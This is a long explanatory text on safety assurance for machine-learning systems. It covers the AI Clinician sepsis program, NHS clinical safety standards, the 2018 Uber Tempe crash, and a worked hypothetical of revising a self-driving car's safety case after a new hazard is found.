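The program learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). It divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, matches the patient to one of 750 typical states and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. The reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive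 care and negative if the patient had died.

That reward doesn't rule out any particular dose. Yan Jia, a safety researcher at York who applied AMLAS to the program, pointed out that no fixed rules stopped it from recommending something obviously dangerous. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) describes the collaboration.

### Four hazardous treatments

AMLAS starts after the hazard analysis, so Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) had to identify the AI Clinician's hazards themselves in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They had no agreed correct dose to compare with, so the clinicians on the team described treatments they considered clearly dangerous. They started with too much or too little of each drug, then refined the definitions over several rounds using their own experience and the medical literature.

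The table lists the four scenarios and how often doctors in the Boston data chose the hazardous treatment for patients in the condition described. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury. Arterial pressure is averaged over a heartbeat, and central venous pressure roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous treatment | Doctors' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
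| A | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 54% of 29,089 |
| B | Arterial pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| C | Arterial pressure at most 55, venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 54% of 661 |
| D | Arterial pressure at least 75, venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid dose, above 240 ml an hour | 37% of 9,409 |

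Some of the doctors' "hazardous" decisions were probably right. The patients whose low pressure went untreated tended to have less organ failure, so their doctors may have judged they could tolerate it. Other patients need unusually high pressure, for example after some brain haemorrhages. The team tried to exclude patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, but accepts that some dying patients remained in the data. Scenario A accounts for about 70% of the decisions the team counted as unsafe, so these doubts affect any overall comparison between the program and the doctors.

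The available records also limited which hazards the team could define. Festor and colleagues name several they left out, such as giving fluid rapidly to a patient with heart failure. All four scenarios concern the dose, so none covers advice that arrives late, advice for the wrong patient or a doctor who dismisses good advice. The project's web page, University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*, mentions five scenarios, but neither the page nor the paper explains the difference.

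### Retraining with a penalty

The original program chose the hazardous treatment less often than the doctors did in scenarios A, B and D. In scenario C, which had far fewer cases, the difference was not statistically significant. The tests treated decisions as independent, although one patient can contribute many decisions, so they probably overstate how certain the differences are.

The team then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for every decision in the data that matched one of the scenarios. They found the size of the penalty by trial and error. Out of 984,269 decision points, the numbers of hazardous choices were:

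- doctors: 21,489 (2.2%);
- original AI Clinician: 20,079 (2.0%);
- retrained AI Clinician: 18,929 (1.9%).

The retrained program therefore made 12% fewer hazardous choices than the doctors and about 6% fewer than the original program. (The doctors' figures for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the total in the text. If the higher number is right, the reduction from the doctors' level is about 16%.)

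Retraining reduced the problem that Jia had found, but nearly 19,000 hazardous recommendations remain because a penalty only lowers a dose's estimated reward. The program still recommends the dose if that estimate is the highest. A separate filter could block every dose that matches the four definitions, but it would also block high doses for patients who need them. Doctors would therefore need a way to override the filter, and somebody would have to analyse the hazards of the override too.

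The penalty appeared to reduce the program's performance only slightly. The estimated value of the program's treatment fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors. Part of the fall is automatic, because the new score includes the penalties. The estimate is also weak evidence about survival, since it uses the records of patients whom doctors treated to predict what would have happened under different treatment.

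The counts of hazardous choices come from the training data, so they don't show how the retrained program would behave with new patients. The team also used the same four scenarios to set the penalties and to measure the improvement, so a lower count was to be expected, and it does not measure hazards outside those scenarios. The project did not cover the AMLAS work on data management or deployment, and Festor and colleagues call their approach "necessary but not sufficient".

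### The record since 2022

Imperial College London next planned to run the program in "shadow mode", with its advice hidden from the doctors on duty. Off-duty intensive care doctors reviewed the recommendations instead. An ethics committee gave a favourable opinion in January 2022, according to the Health Research Authority's summary of the study, *AI Clinician XP1*.

A second study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, was meant to test the program at patients' bedsides in four intensive care units, as a step towards a large randomised trial. It was due to finish in June 2023, but its registry entry dates from February 2023 and its status is now "unknown", so the public record doesn't show whether it took place.

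*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) says clinical use of such programs is still "far from reality". One reason it gives is that a program can score well by imitating doctors even if it has copied how they treat dying patients in palliative care, and can then recommend the same treatment for patients who could recover. The Imperial team had also noticed this problem.

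### Who reads the advice, and when

For a car, the operating domain covers roads, speeds and weather. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* explains that the equivalent in medicine is the clinical pathway, meaning the route a patient takes through care and the people who make decisions along it. A recommendation that is safe on one pathway can be dangerous on another.

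Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, interviewed a small group of doctors and nurses at three London hospitals about the AI Clinician. They learned that experienced nurses adjust vasopressors within limits set by a doctor, so a program that recommends an exact dose doesn't fully match the usual division of work. The interviewees also discussed a real patient for whom the program, seven hours into treatment, recommended nearly twice the fluid and about a third of the vasopressor actually given. One nurse objected to the fluid advice because the patient was passing little urine and might become overloaded. Another accepted it as long as staff kept checking urine output.

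A junior doctor told the researchers that at night, with fewer colleagues around, they would follow the program only if it agreed with their own judgement. That protects patients from some bad advice, but then the program can't correct the doctor's mistakes.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch dangerous advice. They put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor saw six recommendations, two of them unsafe. The researchers had written the recommendations, so the results concern the doctors and not the AI Clinician.

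The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The figure rises to 92% if we include the cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion and reasonably assume that the colleague would have stopped the dose. Among junior doctors, the figures were 79% and 94%, which means much of the protection they provided depended on having somebody to ask. Two junior doctors decided to stop an unsafe dose but let it through after the nurse urged them to. Doctors on a real ward might stop fewer unsafe doses, because those in the simulation had no time pressure and the unsafe doses were extreme.

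Speed matters because a patient's condition changes. Suppose the program recommends a high vasopressor dose at 2 a.m. for a patient whose blood pressure is dangerously low. The nurse treats the patient under an existing prescription, and the pressure recovers. If a doctor reads the old recommendation at 4 a.m. and follows it, the patient may end up in scenario B, although the advice was sound when the program gave it.

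Doctors can also reject good advice, and in the simulation they stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If a hospital still checks its patients as often as it did before adopting the program, rejecting good advice leaves them no worse off than having no program. But if the hospital checks them less often because the program monitors for low blood pressure, the rejected recommendation may have been the patient's best chance of prompt treatment.

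The form of AI advice can change what doctors do. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care doctors imperfect AI advice on complex cases. Doctors who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time; had they always followed the recommendation, they would have done so 31.8% of the time. Doctors who saw a less prescriptive form of advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time. Whoever designs the screen therefore needs safety requirements for it, as well as for the model.

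### Two hazard logs

England has one clinical safety standard for the makers of health software, DCB0129, and another for the organisations that use it, DCB0160. Under these standards, each party writes a clinical safety case and keeps a hazard log, which records every hazard with its causes, risk and controls. A component safety case for a machine learning model would support the maker's clinical safety case. The maker's and hospital's cases would together serve as the wider safety case.

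The hospital starts from the maker's documents. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to provide a hazard log and safety case that are good enough for the hospital to make an informed risk assessment. The hospital has the right to ask for the maker's safety case report, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*. The report lists the controls in the product and any "transferred" controls, which the hospital must put in place. The hospital then looks for further risks in its own setting.

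Excess fluid, the hazard in scenario D, could appear in both logs. This example is illustrative, since there appears to be no published safety case for the AI Clinician under either standard. The maker might list a model error as the cause, with a dose limit and an on-screen warning as controls. It might also transfer a control to the hospital, which would have to ensure that a senior doctor approves every high dose. The hospital might add a cause that the maker can't see, such as nurses on one ward who enter fluid totals only at the end of a shift. The program would then work from an old total and recommend more fluid than the patient can take.

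Until the hospital puts a transferred control in place, the maker's argument relies on something nobody is doing. If no senior doctor is on site at night, the hazard is uncontrolled for half the day, even if the maker has logged it as controlled. The argument for the stop-sign car had the same weakness if nobody told the decision component's developers to filter out false detections.

Both standards date from 2009, and their current versions, DCB0129 4.2 and DCB0160 3.2, date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* states that health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards, and that changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers. NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards* less exactly describes compliance as mandatory.

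NHS England has begun revising its digital clinical safety standards. It ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards*, and plans to publish a response with its proposed approach. Focus groups in 2025 told NHS England that the standards lacked material on AI, on interactions between complex systems and on how organisations should work together. They also wanted stronger monitoring after installation and clearer consequences for organisations that don't comply.

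The NHS guidance on AMLAS fills some of these gaps, but it is only advice and was last edited in February 2023. It advises makers to define the intended use and its limits at the start, and to agree with the hospital who will monitor the model and who will manage changes. If a maker says it can do the monitoring without the hospital, the guidance recommends asking for clear evidence. It doesn't mention DCB0129 or DCB0160, so a project team has to work out which log each piece of AMLAS evidence belongs in.

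### When the hospital uses the software differently

The planned bedside study had strict entry conditions. Imperial College London specified adults in intensive care within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis, with no limits on their treatment, and only senior doctors were to use the program. If a maker adopted these conditions as its description of use, a hospital could depart from them in several ways:

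| Change at the hospital | Why the maker's analysis may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| Junior doctors use the program alone at night | They have no senior colleague to catch the unsafe advice they are unsure about |
| The emergency department adopts it | The program may lack the data it needs |
| A general medical ward adopts it | Staff there don't give vasopressors, so they can't follow part of the advice |
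| Staff use it for patients with limits on treatment | The advice may conflict with the patient's care plan |

Some evidence supports the second row. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, summarises a study of whether the AI Clinician could work in emergency departments. In that study, fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour.

None of these changes makes the component safety case false, because its top claim applies only to the environment the maker described. But the scoping assumption concerned only the maker's pathway, so the requirements may be wrong for the hospital's pathway.

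Staffing on the night shift affects how often the model can be allowed to give unsafe advice. Suppose the maker allows at most one unsafe dose to reach a patient in every 1,000 recommendations. If junior doctors and the colleagues they call stop 94% of unsafe advice, as in the simulation, the model may give unsafe advice up to 16 times in 1,000. If the juniors have nobody to call and stop only 79%, the limit falls to 4. A model that gives unsafe advice 10 times in 1,000 meets the first limit but not the second, even though the model and its test results are the same.

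The hospital has the main duty to notice when use of the software changes, because DCB0160 makes it responsible for assessing how its own staff will use the software. A new installation in the emergency department should prompt a new assessment, but a gradual change is easier to miss. NHS Digital's summary of DCB0160 refers to a "new or modified" system, and a manager who removes a senior doctor from the night rota may not think of that as modifying the software. The maker has to state the intended use clearly enough for the hospital to recognise a departure from it, but the maker may learn of a departure only if the hospital reports it.

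In October 2026 the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on healthcare AI and plans to monitor AI medical devices throughout their use, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*. Monitoring only the model's accuracy would not reveal the change on the night shift. The hospital would also need to record which ward each recommendation went to, who read it, how long they took and whether they could reach a senior colleague.

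## The 2018 Tempe crash: a pedestrian scenario absent from the design

In Tempe, Arizona, Uber both designed the driving software and ran the test cars, whereas a hospital may use software in conditions that its maker never analysed. Uber's drivers regularly met people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, but the software design did not account for them. On 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night.

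The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash for 20 months. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a Volvo SUV, fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, driving a fixed 11.2-mile loop. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. An employee, the "vehicle operator", supervised from the driver's seat.

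### The last six seconds

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then predicted its path. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when the radar first detected Herzberg, 107 metres ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
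| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

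At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so and registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² each second. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

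The system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about five seconds later. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

These rules left the software almost no way to deal with a real emergency. After the delay, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. But a real emergency already required more braking than those limits allowed, and after another second at nearly the same speed, the car would need even more. Unless the hazard moved away or turned out to be false, the software would leave the emergency to the operator.

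### How the design shaped the prediction

The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its earlier positions. The goal depended on how the software classified the object. It generally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as stationary. A pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk had no explicit goal either.

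Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history. Without earlier positions, it could not work out how Herzberg was moving, so it treated her as stationary. When the classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or bicycle would. Both predictions placed her outside the car's path until she was almost in front of it.

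NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". It gives this as the reason the software neither classified Herzberg as a pedestrian nor predicted her path. The omission explains the failed prediction better than the failed classification. According to the final report, the software could identify pedestrians, and if it kept classifying someone as a pedestrian, it might use that person's speed to predict a crossing outside a crosswalk. The final report also notes that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. Neither document establishes why the software failed to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian.

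### The other causes

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against their complacency contributed to the crash, and it attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Two further factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

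The NTSB did not name the missing pedestrian scenario among these causes. It covered the scenario in a separate finding that Uber had not adequately managed the foreseeable risk from its software's limitations. Because experimental software will make mistakes, the NTSB put much of its emphasis on the safeguards that should have protected people from them.

Uber's main protection was the operator. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. But Uber had evidence that operators were not always attentive. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, even though supervisors rarely checked the videos from inside the cars. In autumn 2017, it also stopped putting a second employee in each car. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse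 as it becomes more reliable.

The Volvo's own emergency braking could have added protection, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. These results are optimistic because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British research organisation, also recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

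Any of these protections might have saved Herzberg without changing how Uber's software predicted paths, so the missing scenario was one of several contributing factors. It mattered because it made the car depend on the operator in a situation common on city streets.

### Tests the perception software could have passed

Suppose Uber had given its perception developers requirements like those for the stop-sign detector. The software might have passed several plausible tests:

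- **Detecting objects:** The requirement is to detect any object within 80 metres in 95% of frames. The car detected Herzberg from 107 metres and tracked her until the crash, so it might have passed this test even on the recording of the crash itself.
- **Recognising pedestrians at crosswalks:** The software could identify pedestrians, and this test would include nobody who crossed elsewhere.
- **Recognising objects in ordinary driving:** Near the crash site, officials counted 66 pedestrians in a day, compared with about 16,800 northbound vehicles. Even if the software failed on everyone who crossed there, its average score would hardly change.

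The perception software was still flawed. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so it would have failed a recognition test on the crash recording. But its developers would have had little reason to test it on such a recording if nobody had told them that people crossed outside crosswalks.

The developers would also have needed to know that a change of classification removed the tracking history. Suppose a classifier updates ten times a second and is correct 95% of the time. It makes a mistake about once every two seconds, and each isolated mistake resets the history twice, once when the label changes and once when it changes back. The prediction software would repeatedly lose the information it needed, so the developers would have to limit how often the label changed as well as how often it was wrong.

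Asking what the whole car would do if somebody crossed here, away from a crosswalk, would have exposed the gap. An analysis of operating scenarios, like the one SACE sets out for the office robot, should raise that question. The road layout was also a clue that people might cross there. The wide central reservation had a brick area that looked like a path, along with signs telling pedestrians not to cross.

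To answer the question, engineers would have had to analyse the whole system, from the sensors to the brakes. Under Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop from 44 mph (calculated from the limits in the NTSB's report). The software therefore had to predict the crossing a little more than two seconds before impact. At that point in the crash, it still predicted that Herzberg would travel along the next lane. The whole system would have failed a test of this requirement, even if the perception software had passed all three tests above.

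Uber was already using motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to look out for jaywalkers, and it could have used the same dummies to test the software. It is unclear from the NTSB's reports whether Uber tried this, but after the crash an internal audit recommended more track tests and said that cars should consistently have to pass them before going on public roads, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*.

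### Which earlier step failed

Uber published no component safety case for its perception software, and the first AMLAS manual came out three years after the crash. The crash therefore shows what can happen when a design leaves out a scenario, but not that an AMLAS argument failed or that anyone relied on a false scoping assumption in a written safety case.

The public record also does not show why the scenario was missing. The software team may never have listed it as a hazard, may have listed it but underrated the risk, or may have decided that the operator would deal with it. The last explanation is plausible because the operators' training shows that somebody at Uber expected jaywalkers. If so, Uber's mistake was to allocate a safety requirement to a person who could not reliably meet it. Uber may also have planned to add the scenario later, since it was preparing some technical changes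 before the crash, but the NTSB does not say which ones.

Uber's organisation made any of these mistakes harder to catch. It had a technical system safety team, but no formal safety plan and no dedicated manager for the risks of road testing. The head of operations also managed those risks, without experience in safety management. Information from the road may also have reached designers slowly. *What's my role?* (2024), a study of who was responsible for the crash, mentions an earlier analysis that found there was too much test data to learn from quickly.

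A hazard analysis should use information such as the operators' experience. The operators the NTSB interviewed, including the one in the crash, said they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving, though the final report elsewhere says "occasionally". Uber could have found the gap by comparing its list of scenarios with its operators' reports.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it had changed the software in several ways:

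- The software could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It kept an object's tracking history when the classification changed.
- It no longer delayed braking in an emergency, and it braked even if it could only reduce the speed of a collision.
- It could build up braking four times as fast.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while Uber's system was driving.

The first two changes deal with the prediction problem, and the others reduce the harm if a prediction is still wrong. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software registered the emergency. The recorded speeds suggest that if it had started braking then, it would have hit her at about 35 mph under the old limit on how quickly braking could build up, and at about 23 mph under the new one, assuming maximum braking stayed at 7 m/s². Removing the delay would have helped only slightly without the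 faster build-up.

Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash with software from September 2018. It told the NTSB that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. Uber said the car would have started braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided her.

This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the problem for this particular crossing. It is weaker evidence for other crossings, because Uber's engineers already knew the case they had to solve. The new version also included other changes, so the simulation does not show how much each one helped, or whether the old classifier would have been good enough with the new prediction rules.

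Uber also changed the test conditions. Its cars returned to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two employees in each car and a camera that detected when the driver looked away. At 25 mph, a car needs about 70% less distance to brake than at 45 mph. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the braking delay, but that result came from these slower tests.

In November 2018, Uber published a report on its approach to safety. The blog post *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018) noted that the report explained how Uber used perception but not how Uber planned to validate it, apart from road tests and possibly simulations of situations seen on the road.

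### The safety case framework

On 16 July 2019, Uber published a framework for a safety case covering the whole vehicle and its operation. Quartz's *Uber's launched its safety case for self-driving cars* reports the framework's top claim as Uber's "self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". The framework divided this into smaller claims about matters such as hardware, software, testing and staff training. It therefore covered both the software and the human operator, whose combined failure had led to the crash.

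A framework like this lists what a company has to show but does not supply the evidence. Three weeks earlier, Uber's director of product safety engineering had written on a slide that the safety case itself was still in development (Kenner (2019), in *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*). Uber called the framework imperfect and invited other companies to adapt it.

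Hunter (2019), in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, welcomed the publication but noted that it only summarized the top layers, without the supporting strategy or context. That context would include whether people might cross away from crosswalks. A company could therefore adopt all of Uber's top-level claims and still leave out the scenario in which Herzberg was killed, unless it also had to justify its list of scenarios.

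The approach continued after Uber's own programme ended. Aurora, a self-driving vehicle company in which Uber has held a large stake, built its framework on the same five principles as Uber's: proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Wagner and Carlan (2024) write in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that safety cases have become best practice for autonomous vehicles since 2020, when UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the vehicles' safety, was published. Uber now works with other companies that develop autonomous vehicles and publishes safety guidelines for those companies (Uber, 2025).

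## Revising the argument when a new hazard is found

After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software, its test conditions and its safety argument. Any team that finds a gap in its hazard analysis has to make similar changes and work out which parts of its existing safety case it can still use. The car with the stop-sign detector is a useful example because its hazard analysis covered only fixed signs. The events and figures below are hypothetical.

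Suppose ten of these cars are on trial in the UK with safety drivers. At some roadworks there, traffic in both directions shares a single lane, and a worker at each end holds a board with a red STOP face and a green GO face. One car is approaching at 40 mph when a worker 30 metres ahead turns the board to STOP. The car doesn't slow down, so the safety driver brakes as hard as possible and stops just past the worker.

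Engineers replay the recording and find that the detector ignored the board. They then simulate what the car would have done if the detector had labelled the board "stop sign". The simulated car stops and waits for a gap, as it would at an ordinary stop sign, then drives into the single lane against oncoming traffic. The team therefore can't solve the problem just by making the detector more sensitive.

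### Finding out what the discovery affects

Tim Kelly and John McDermid of the University of York set out a method for such cases in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (2001). It has five steps:

1. Recognise that something has challenged the safety case.
2. Express the challenge in terms of the diagram, by naming the claim, context item, assumption or evidence in doubt.
3. Follow the links in the diagram to find everything the challenge might affect.
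4. Decide how to repair the argument.
5. Make the repair, and check whether it has damaged anything else.

Doubt about a piece of evidence also casts doubt on the claims above it that rely on it, while doubt about an assumption can affect the claim it is attached to and everything beneath that claim. Anyone can follow the lines in the argument diagram to find the parts that might be affected, but an engineer has to judge which of them are.

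The team should first write a short, factual record with the date, place, software version and a link to the recording. They should note that the hazard analysis didn't include hand-held signs, so the scoping assumption, A1.1, is in doubt. They should also list what is still unknown, such as how often this has happened before. The engineers search three months of recordings and find 14 more boards. All of them showed GO, and the detector had ignored every one.

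The table shows what happens to the main parts of the argument, first when the team finds the hazard and then when it retrains the detector.

| Part of the argument | When the team finds the hazard | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores on fixed signs | Survive | Fall, because they describe the old model |
| G2.2: the model meets its ML safety requirements | Survives | Needs new tests |
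| G2.3: those requirements reflect the allocated ones | Survives for the original three | Needs an argument for the new ones |
| G1.1: the component meets its allocated requirements | True, but only of an incomplete list | Needs a new argument for the full list |
| A1.1: the allocated requirements are correct | Falls | Depends on the new hazard analysis |
| Wider case: the lists of scenarios and hazards are complete enough | Falls | Needs a new analysis and review |
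| Wider case: each level of the design received the right requirements | Needs rechecking | Needs an argument for each new requirement |
| Wider case: the car is sufficiently safe | Falls wherever boards may appear | Needs all of the above |

A team that looks only at its component safety case may underestimate the problem, because almost everything in that case still holds even though the car nearly hit somebody (middle column). The team has to repeat even the tests on fixed signs (last column), because retraining can change the model's response to any image. With conventional software, engineers can sometimes argue that a small change did not affect most of the program.

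Later research suggests that companies do much of this work by hand. In *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*, De la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016) collected 97 responses from practitioners in 28 countries and found little automation. Most respondents analysed the impact of changes during development. The hand-held board turned up after development, when the people who wrote the original argument may have moved to other projects. In their review *Safety Case Maintenance*, Carlan, Gallina and Soima (2021) note that safety standards call for companies to keep their safety cases up to date but give little detail on how to do it.

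### Restricting the car

Repairing the argument will take months, so the team first shrinks the operating domain to exclude roadworks. It also has to update context item C1.1, because otherwise the safety case would not describe the environment the cars actually drive in.

The restriction also needs its own evidence. The team could plan routes around the highway authority's list of roadworks, but the list won't include emergency repairs, such as those to a burst water main. If the fleet would normally pass 200 sites a month and the list contains 95% of them, the cars will still reach about ten. The team could also have the car look for cones and warning signs and alert the safety driver, but the software that does this is probably another machine learning component, which will need safety requirements too. If the cars had no safety drivers, the team would have to consider stopping the trial.

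### Reopening the hazard analysis

When the team adds "hand-held board at roadworks" to the list of hazards, it should also examine why the original analysis missed it. The original analysts had treated signs as part of the road, so they never considered that a person might be holding one. The team should therefore ask who else can tell a car to stop.

In the UK, the answers include police officers and school crossing patrols, who carry a STOP sign on a pole. The restriction keeps the cars away from roadworks but not from schools, so the team extends it to roads with crossing patrols at the start and end of the school day.

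The analysts also consider boards that the car should ignore. A worker may carry a board back to a van with STOP still showing, or leave it propped against a fence. A car that brakes suddenly for such a board could cause a crash among the vehicles behind.

For the roadworks hazard, the team writes a new system safety requirement: the car shall stop before a hand-held board that turns to STOP when the car is 30 metres away or more. According to the earlier formula for stopping distance, a car with a one-second delay and braking at 3.4 m/s² can stop within 30 metres only if it is travelling at 25 mph or less. The car therefore has to slow down even when the board shows GO, in case it turns to STOP.

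The team chooses 20 mph to leave a margin and allocates the work as follows:

- **Detector:** report any hand-held board, with the face it shows, from 85 metres away, and report a change of face within half a second.
- **Object database:** replace the old face as soon as the detector reports a new one, instead of treating the board as a fixed sign.
- **Decision component:** slow to 20 mph before the car is within 30 metres of the board, and after stopping for it, wait for GO.

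The 85 metres is based on the distance the car needs to slow down. The car covers 18 metres in the one-second delay and 35 metres while it slows from 40 to 20 mph, and it must finish slowing 30 metres from the board, for a total of 83 metres. The existing requirement, SR1, begins at 80 metres, so it would have been slightly too short even if the team had added boards to its definition of a stop sign.

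At 20 mph, the car travels about 4.5 metres in the half second the detector may take to report the change, then needs another 21 metres to react and stop. That leaves about 4.5 of the 30 metres to spare. The 30 metres is still an assumption about how road workers behave, and the team needs evidence for it, perhaps from the people who train the workers. If workers often turn the board when a car is 20 metres away, the team has to redo the calculation.

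### From the new requirement to a new model

The detector now has to recognise fixed stop signs, STOP faces and GO faces. The old ML safety requirement, MLR1, sets a minimum mean average precision of 0.90, which is no longer adequate because the mean covers all three types. A detector that scores 0.97 on fixed signs, 0.95 on GO faces and only 0.78 on STOP faces averages 0.90 and would pass, even though recognising STOP faces is the most urgent task. The team therefore sets a separate minimum for each type. It also limits how often the detector may report the wrong face for 15 frames in a row (half a second at 30 frames a second).

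Three months of driving produced images of only 15 boards, so the developers next film staged roadworks and add simulated ones. Their data requirements cover boards at an angle, partly hidden behind the worker, in rain, and at night. The developers also need images of boards that nobody is using, because without those the model may learn to stop for every red disc.

For verification, the testers need different sites and different people. If they train the detector on the recording of the near miss, they will learn very little from its success on that recording. The number of separate turns of the board matters more than the number of frames, because sixty frames of the same worker turning the same board count as one turn. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of turns, the testers need about 300 turns with no misses, or about 470 with one miss.

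The developers then have to rerun the old tests on the retrained detector. Suppose its score on fixed signs has slipped from 0.93 to 0.91. That still meets the requirement, but the developers should check whether the drop is spread evenly across conditions or comes mostly from one, such as glare.

The team gathers deployment evidence last. On a closed track, a person turns a board at 30 metres while the car approaches, and testers check that the detector, database, decision component and brakes work together. The tests reveal that, as a side effect of the repair, the car now slows to 20 mph for a board that shows GO, when the driver behind expects it to keep going. Kelly and McDermid tell engineers to look for this sort of damage from a repair, and the team returns to the hazard analysis to address it. The car could slow down earlier and more gently, but the detector would then have to detect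 the board from further away.

Once it has dealt with this, the team can lift the restriction at roadworks, initially with safety drivers. The restriction around school crossing patrols stays, because none of the new evidence covers them.

### Indicators for claims and assumptions

The team learned about the boards from a near miss, but would rather have learned from routine monitoring. UL 4600, the autonomous-vehicle standard, calls for safety performance indicators. Its principal author, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, describes these as measurements with thresholds tied to claims in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false or its evidence is inadequate, and somebody has to investigate. An average speed or a passenger satisfaction score is a safety performance indicator only if a claim depends on it.

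An indicator for the claim about the detector might be the share of stop signs it misses, with a threshold of 0.1%. Over three months, the fleet passed 6,000 fixed stop signs and the detector missed three, so the indicator stood at 0.05%, half the threshold. The detector also missed all 15 hand-held boards, but these didn't affect the indicator because the team didn't count them as stop signs. Counting them would have raised the figure to 18 out of 6,015, or 0.3%, three times the threshold.

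An indicator for the scoping assumption has to count something that the requirements leave out. For this car, it could be the number of times anyone or anything signaled the car to stop in a way that none of its requirements covered. The threshold would be zero, since a single confirmed case shows that the list of requirements is incomplete.

Such an indicator is hard to measure, because the detector can't count cases it doesn't recognise. The team could review every occasion when a safety driver took over, and invite complaints from road crews. Reviewers could also watch random footage without a list of signs to look for. But if the fleet recorded 90,000 minutes of video and a board appeared in only 15 of them, the reviewers would have to watch about 16,000 minutes, or 270 hours, for a 95% chance of seeing one. The takeovers are far fewer and more likely to be informative, although reviewing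 them would have missed all 14 boards that showed GO.

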